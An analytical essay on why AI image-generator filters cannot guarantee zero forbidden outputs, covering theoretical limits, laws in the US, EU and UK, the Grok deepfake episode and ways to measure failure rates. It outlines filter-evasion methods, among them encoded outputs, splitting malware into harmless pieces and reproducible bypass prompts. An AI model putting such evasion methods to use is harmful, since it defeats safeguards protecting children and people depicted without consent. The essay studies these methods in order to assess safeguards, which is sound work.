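The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't show that every real model has such a weakness. Quanta Magazine presents the result more broadly, as proof that filters will always have holes. It also reports that researchers exploited the gap between filter and model in several chatbots in 2025, which is some practical evidence for concern.

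On an image service, even a well-disguised request has to produce a picture, which a filter can check. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. They have a second theorem, about outputs, that applies even to filters more powerful than the model, but it concerns harm that is hard to detect. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers.

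Explicit nudity is much easier to see, so the second theorem doesn't rule out a very good filter for it, though it doesn't show that one exists. OpenAI's filters together missed about 4% of forbidden pictures in one of its tests. More computing wouldn't help a filter judge consent, because a picture doesn't contain that information.

Ball and colleagues also argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary, because the developer could use the filter's technology instead. This argument is less convincing for pictures, because a system can recognise a forbidden picture without being able to draw one. A company could therefore reasonably use more computing to check a picture than to make it.

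An older argument, in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), starts from Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a particular property. Language models can write programs, so no filter can reliably recognise every harmful program they might write. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

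It doesn't apply to finished pictures either. There are a finite number of pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel, about 2 to the power of 25 million, so in principle a table could list the right verdict for each one. The table would be far too large to make, and people would disagree about some of the verdicts, but neither problem makes the question undecidable.

Glukhov and colleagues also make an argument that covers outputs of limited length. If the model can put its answer into a code that only the user can read, any harmless-looking output could encode a forbidden one, so the filter must allow everything or nothing. This assumes that the model can apply the code correctly and that the coded version is as forbidden as the original. The problem is serious for text that contains dangerous instructions, but it matters less for a filter that looks for visible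 nudity, unless the generator can hide one picture inside another.

In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST said one of its scientists had proved a broader result, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

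The proof doesn't establish that conclusion. It shows that we can't prove that every program able to produce a certain prompt is longer than a given length. A filter can block the prompt without such a proof. For example, a filter that refuses everything would let no harmful prompt through, yet the theorem would still apply to it. Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the proof, is that developers keep searching for weaknesses and fixing them until an attack takes more resources than attackers have.

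### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

A filter can classify every output correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe how someone could ask a language model for harmless pieces of a program in separate conversations, so that the filter never checks the whole program, and then assemble the pieces into malware.

The same can happen with pictures. Someone could ask for a portrait of a politician and a separate picture of a riot, then combine them with ordinary editing software into a fake news photograph. Neither picture breaks a rule, so the service's failure rate stays at zero. A filter on finished pictures can't prevent this, because the harmful picture doesn't exist until after the service has delivered both parts.

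Glukhov and colleagues recognise that the argument holds only if the user knows how to combine the parts and the parts provide something the user didn't already have. Someone who can make a convincing fake from two harmless pictures could often have started with two real photographs, so the generator may not have made much difference.

### Reaching zero by construction

A service can guarantee that it never delivers a forbidden picture if it delivers only pictures people have already approved. Glukhov and colleagues describe a text version of this, in which the system chooses from a list of approved answers instead of writing new ones. If the allowed requests are also fixed, a lookup table can replace the model.

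For pictures, this would be a searchable library. At ten seconds per picture, one person could check 10,000 pictures in about 28 hours. The failure rate would be zero if the reviewers made no mistakes and the rules didn't change. Adversarial prompting wouldn't work against such a service, because no prompt could produce a picture that isn't in the library.

A service could offer more variety by letting users combine approved elements. Suppose a greeting card has five parts, such as a background and a character, with 20 options for each. That allows 3.2 million cards, which one person could check in about four and a half working years. A sixth such part would raise this to 64 million cards and about 90 working years. Checking only the elements separately would be much quicker, but two harmless elements can make an offensive card together. The service would have to keep the number of combinations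 small or find simple rules that exclude every bad one.

The guarantee also stops holding once users can upload a photograph or type their own message on the card, because nobody has checked those in advance. Most people use an image generator because it can draw things that nobody has prepared, and a company can't give this kind of guarantee for a general-purpose generator like that.

### When anyone can download the model

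All these safeguards work best when a company controls the service. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the filters around it. The developer also can't count how many pictures people make or how many are harmful, so no one can measure a failure rate per output.

Friedrich and colleagues argue that this makes clean training data more important for open-weight models, because its effects are part of the model and harder to remove than a separate filter. But the experiment with the cartoon creature shows a limit of this approach: fine-tuning taught the model something its original training data had never contained. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering children out of the training data offers no protection for open-weight models.

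Open-weight models also seem to be getting less safe. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same test prompts to 17 of them, released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. They caution that developers haven't necessarily become more careless, because a model that draws more realistically will also produce more pictures that a judge recognises as unsafe.

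## What standard do laws and companies set, and can any image model meet it?

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose image generator will never deliver a forbidden picture, so it matters what the law requires. A rule can forbid every failure, set a maximum failure rate, require reasonable safeguards, or require a company to remove a picture once someone reports it.

| Standard | Could a general image service meet it? | Could anyone confirm that it had? |
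|---|---|---|
| No failures | Only by luck, if the service is large | No, though one picture can show that it hadn't |
| A maximum failure rate | Yes, if the limit is loose enough | At one in a million, with a good judge; at one in a billion, hardly |
| Reasonable safeguards | Yes | Partly, because someone has to decide what is reasonable |
| Removal after a report | Yes, for pictures it hosts | Yes, by timing the removals |

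### When a single picture is illegal

US federal law on CSAM comes closest to a standard of no failures, because even one picture is illegal. But a company isn't automatically guilty of a crime when its filters miss one, because the main offences of distributing and possessing CSAM apply to people who act knowingly, and a company usually doesn't know about a picture its filters missed. Once it knows, it must report the picture to NCMEC.

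The law is less strict about abuse pictures that involve no real child. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, explain that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers such pictures when they are computer-generated, unless they are obscene. Nearly all sexually explicit pictures of children would count as obscene, so the First Amendment protects few of them. Several federal appeals courts have also ruled that it doesn't protect pictures made by altering images of real children.

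The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, tried a stricter approach in a 2025 case against Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. It claimed that letting users share even one piece of CSAM was an unfair trade practice. Aylo settled, so no court ruled on the claim, and DiResta and Szóka think judges should be sceptical of it. Under the settlement, Aylo agreed to check before publication that everyone shown in an upload is an adult who consented. An inspector can verify that Aylo carries out these checks, even though the checks will sometimes fail.

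A company can never prove that it has met a standard of no failures. Even if someone used a perfect judge to check every picture OpenAI's service made in a week and found no failures, they could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the failure rate was below about one in 1.3 billion. Judging sexual pictures of adults would also require knowing who had consented.

The UK's newer offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 wasn't yet in force in August. It seems to be aimed at tools that people make or adapt to create abuse images, and much less at general services whose filters sometimes fail.

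### What companies mean by "zero tolerance"

In January 2026, X said it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation", as Conger and colleagues reported. This could mean that X punishes everyone it catches, or that Grok never makes sexualised pictures of children. The first could be true even if Grok's filters failed constantly. The second is a claim about the failure rate, and researchers estimated that Grok had just posted thousands of these pictures, which is strong evidence against it.

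Elon Musk's comments suggest yet another meaning, a promise to fix failures quickly rather than to prevent them all. According to DiResta and Szóka, he said on 14 January that he wasn't aware of any naked underage pictures from Grok, blamed "adversarial hacking", and said that the company fixes unexpected results immediately. But hacking is a poor explanation for most of what happened, since simple, direct requests had worked.

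The wording can have legal consequences. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, on 23 November 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against the company. Both states allege that the companies behind Grok misled consumers about its safeguards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Oregon also alleges that the companies broke its trade law by releasing Grok without good enough protections, whatever they had told consumers. If the first argument succeeds, a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, but that would not protect it from Oregon's additional argument.

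OpenAI is more cautious in its child-safety guide for developers, where it calls its recommendations a starting point rather than "a universal standard of care".

### Why a numerical limit is hard to write

The American, British and European rules on these pictures don't set a maximum failure rate. One reason may be that any limit high enough to verify by testing would look indefensible.

If a regulator allowed one CSAM failure per million pictures, a tester with a perfect judge could check compliance with about 3 million clean pictures, or 6 million if the judge caught only half of all failures. Any large service could run that test. But at OpenAI's volume, the limit would permit 4,000 abuse pictures a week, which few politicians would want to support. A limit of one in a billion would be easier to defend, but even with a perfect judge, a tester would need 3 billion clean pictures for every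 new version.

A limit on failures per picture delivered also rewards a company for attracting harmless users, because they lower the rate without preventing any failures. The regulator could instead limit failures per harmful request. It would then need a rule for which requests count as harmful, and the company would have a reason to count as many easily blocked requests as possible.

Numerical limits could work better for gore or hateful pictures, where the public already tolerates some failures and Facebook has published rates for such content for years. The regulator would still have to set the definition, because a small change in what counts as hateful could change the rate more than any improvement in the filters.

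### The EU's test of reasonable safeguards

An EU ban on AI systems that make CSAM, or sexual pictures of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

The exact wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act. A company may not put a system on the EU market in either of these cases:

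- Making the forbidden pictures is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design or features make such pictures a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Undressing apps fall under the first case, and a general image service could fall under the second. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added the ban, explains that "adequate" safeguards have to match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures. Copying competitors is therefore not enough if their filters are bad. But the phrase "sufficiently reduce" allows some failures.

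The same introduction lists possible safeguards, including cleaner training data, training the model to refuse, filters on prompts and pictures, and ways to detect abusive users. OpenAI's image service already uses several of these, so a general service can probably comply. A regulator can check that the safeguards exist and try to get past them, but it has no numerical threshold for deciding when the risk is low enough.

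The word "reproducible" could matter more than the average failure rate. A service that fails once in a billion pictures can still have a prompt that gets past its filter half the time. If that prompt spreads online, anyone can reproduce the result, and the low average may not protect the company unless it fixes the problem. It is less clear whether a prompt that works once in 20 tries counts as reproducible. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

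The ban on sexual pictures of adults covers only realistic pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. A partly nude picture that shows neither is outside the ban, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January would probably be legal under it. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, though, so some bikini pictures could be illegal.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A startup with a turnover of €1 million would therefore pay at most €70,000, which may not deter someone running a profitable undressing app. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can also go directly to court.

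### The UK's test of proportionate measures

The UK's Online Safety Act requires social networks to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering illegal content, including CSAM and non-consensual sexual pictures of adults. Networks must also limit how long such pictures stay up and remove them swiftly once they know about them. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

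Ofcom says its job is to judge whether companies have taken "appropriate steps", so one illegal picture doesn't automatically put a company in breach. A large service can meet this standard. In February 2026, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices it controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. An audit like this can easily find a weakness as large as Grok's in January. If 3,000 attempts all failed, that would show a success rate below about 1 in 1,000 for attempts of that kind.

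But the act has a large gap. According to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026), Ofcom said that its powers over illegal pictures from standalone chatbots are limited and that its investigation covers X but not xAI. Ofcom can act on a fake nude that appears on X, but it might not be able to if a standalone chatbot made the same picture for one user in private. Most image services deliver their pictures this way.

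### Removing pictures after a complaint

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such pictures, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request.

Any competent social network can meet this standard. It is also the easiest to verify, because an inspector only has to compare the time of each request with the time of removal. But the inspector should check for the pictures from more than one account. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on 18 November over sexualised pictures that Grok allegedly made of her. She alleges that after she reported them, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual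 Images* (2026). This is unproven, but if it is true, a victim checking from her own account would have thought the pictures were gone.

Removing pictures quickly does little to limit how many a generator makes. At its January rate of 190 sexualised pictures a minute, Grok could have made about 550,000 in 48 hours. DiResta and Szóka point out that the act doesn't require Grok to block someone from uploading a reported picture again to make a new version. The new version isn't an identical copy, so the victim would have to report it separately. If the user keeps the picture on a private computer, the company has nothing to remove and the victim may never learn that it exists.

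Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, said that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", EUbusiness reported. Removal still helps when a picture is spreading, because each new viewer adds to the harm, but it can't replace safeguards that work before anyone sees the picture, such as filters and the model's training.

### What the cases over Grok have decided

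The lawsuits in the United States have mostly produced rulings on procedure so far. A federal judge in California let women suing over Grok's pictures of them stay anonymous, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A judge refused to pause a proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides whether xAI's safeguards were good enough.

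Another proposed class action makes the more serious claim that xAI knowingly lets Grok create nonconsensual sexual images, including CSAM, and then trains Grok on them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiffs could prove this, the case would be about what xAI knowingly allowed rather than filters that sometimes fail. The state lawsuits are also unresolved.

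Ofcom has been investigating X in the UK since 12 January. In October, it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. The regulator had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see restricted pornography, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to protect children, and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

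Governments have got faster results by acting outside the courts. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within weeks, and DiResta and Szóka credit foreign regulators and public outrage for X's decision to add restrictions. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated pictures were still on the platform.

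### Should a company close a feature it can't make safe?

Some people think a company that can't exclude CSAM shouldn't offer the feature at all. Ireland took a similar position in its comments to the Council of the EU (2026), supporting a ban on AI systems that "enable" the generation of CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. Read literally, that would cover any generator that could ever make such an image. But Ireland also asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, so it probably didn't want to ban them all. The FTC's claim against Aylo, that even one piece of CSAM is too many, rests on a similar idea.

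One argument for this view is that the victims get nothing in return for the risk. A driver accepts some danger for the convenience of a car, but a child whose photograph someone turns into an abuse picture never agreed to any. A counterargument is that cars also endanger pedestrians, and society responds with speed limits and brakes instead of banning cars. People who favour closing the feature could reply that cars are much harder to give up than a tool for editing photographs of strangers.

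They can also point out that the company knows far more about its failures than anyone else, so it should have to show that the feature is safe. This seems fair if "safe" means something a company can show. If it means zero failures, no general image model could pass, however good its filters. Only a service limited to pictures that people have already approved could meet that standard.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of automated systems, wants companies to take responsibility for tools that make sexual deepfakes easy. But its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that holding a company liable for every conceivable use of its product would cause significant problems. It recommends banning image generators that lack reasonable safeguards and leaving others legal. DiResta and Szóka also favour safeguards over a ban on the technology. They expect that heavy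 penalties for every missed picture would lead companies to block a lot of lawful material. The arithmetic supports this expectation, since a single filter strict enough to miss only 1 in 100,000 harmful pictures could block nearly half of all harmless ones.

A ban could also push people towards services with weaker filters. Suppose a strict service receives 400,000 harmful requests a week and lets four through. If it closed and the same requests went to a service that lets through 1 in 1,000, 400 would get through each week. Closing the strict service could do real damage, because many of these people ask once and give up when it refuses.

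That argument depends on the weaker service staying open. If the ban applied to every company, people would have to turn to illegal services or run an open-weight model themselves, and many wouldn't bother. The Grok episode suggests that convenience matters a lot, because the number of pictures jumped after X introduced one-click editing. Determined abusers already use open models, so the effect of a general ban would depend on how many casual users followed them, which nobody seems to have measured.

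A law could instead make a company pay for each failure. At $1 million per failure, a failure rate of one in a billion would cost a tenth of a cent per picture, or $208 million a year at OpenAI's volume. A rate of one in a million would cost $1 per picture, which would ruin most services. Such a law would give companies a strong reason to improve without requiring perfection. But they would pay only for failures that somebody discovered, so they would also have a reason not to look for failures.

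A company can also turn off one risky feature and keep the rest of the service. When Google's Gemini produced historically absurd pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, Google switched off Gemini's image generation until it had fixed the problem. DiResta and Szóka contrast this with X, which responded to far more harmful pictures by charging for the feature. X could have suspended the editing of uploaded photographs while still letting people make harmless pictures, such as landscapes.

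### What a company can promise and measure

A narrow rule is easier to test than a promise of safety. If the rule is that a service never changes the clothing of real people, a judge can compare the original photograph with the result and doesn't have to decide whether the result is sexual. Testers can also use photographs of adult volunteers, which they can't do for CSAM.

The exact wording of a rule matters. Under X's restriction on revealing clothing, Grok still put people in leotards. A rule against all changes of clothing would prevent this, but it would also block the tools that let shoppers try on clothes virtually. The EU's ban specifically allows for such tools.

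Companies can also publish how much effort it takes to get past their filters. For example, a company could report that outside experts with $20,000 and two weeks found no prompt that worked more than 1% of the time. To support this, the experts would need to run each promising prompt about 300 times without a success. The report would cover only the attacks they tried, but it would be far more informative than a score on a fixed set of prompts, because readers could compare the budget with what a real attacker might spend. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI have published similar measurements for language models, in hours and dollars, so the method is practical.

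Once someone finds a prompt that gets past the filter, the damage depends on how quickly the company notices and blocks it. The company should measure its response time from the prompt's first success. If people use a prompt for ten days before anyone reports it, and the company blocks it two hours after the report, a stated response time of two hours would be misleading. The company can usually find the first success by searching its records, if it has kept them. It should also publish how long its slowest fixes took, since one prompt that works for a month can cause more failures than 50 that each work for an hour.

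The number of banned accounts is harder to interpret, because if it doubles, there may be twice as much abuse or the company may have become better at finding it. It would help to know how many forbidden pictures users obtained before the company banned them, and how many banned users came back under new accounts. A company could at least estimate how many came back, since OpenAI advises developers to use email addresses and device identifiers to look for returning offenders.

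Similarly, the number of reports to NCMEC doesn't show how often a filter fails. OpenAI reports uploads and requests as well as finished pictures, so a service could file thousands of reports without a single failure. A company could solve this by publishing separate totals for requests, uploads and pictures that it delivered. The quality of the reports also matters, and OpenAI's guide recommends including details such as IP addresses, which help investigators identify the suspect and send the case to the right country.

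None of these measures replaces an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. A company could produce one by checking a random sample of delivered pictures every month. Suppose it checks 10 million with an automatic judge that has 70% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. People then look at the roughly 10,000 flagged pictures, which takes about 28 hours at ten seconds each, and confirm 12 failures. The calculation goes as follows:

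1. The judge catches 70% of failures, so checking 10 million pictures is equivalent to checking 7 million with a perfect judge.
2. Twelve failures in 7 million is about 1.7 per million, or 6,900 a week at OpenAI's volume.
3. With only 12 failures, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 3,500 to 12,000 a week.
4. If the judge's recall could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the range widens to about 2,800 to 17,000.

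Such a range is wide, but the public would learn much more from it than from "zero tolerance". A regulator could see whether the number was falling from month to month, and an outside auditor could recheck part of the sample. If a service failed only once in a billion pictures, a sample of 10 million would almost always contain no failures. The company could then say its failure rate was probably below about one in 2.3 million, but would need other evidence for any stronger claim.
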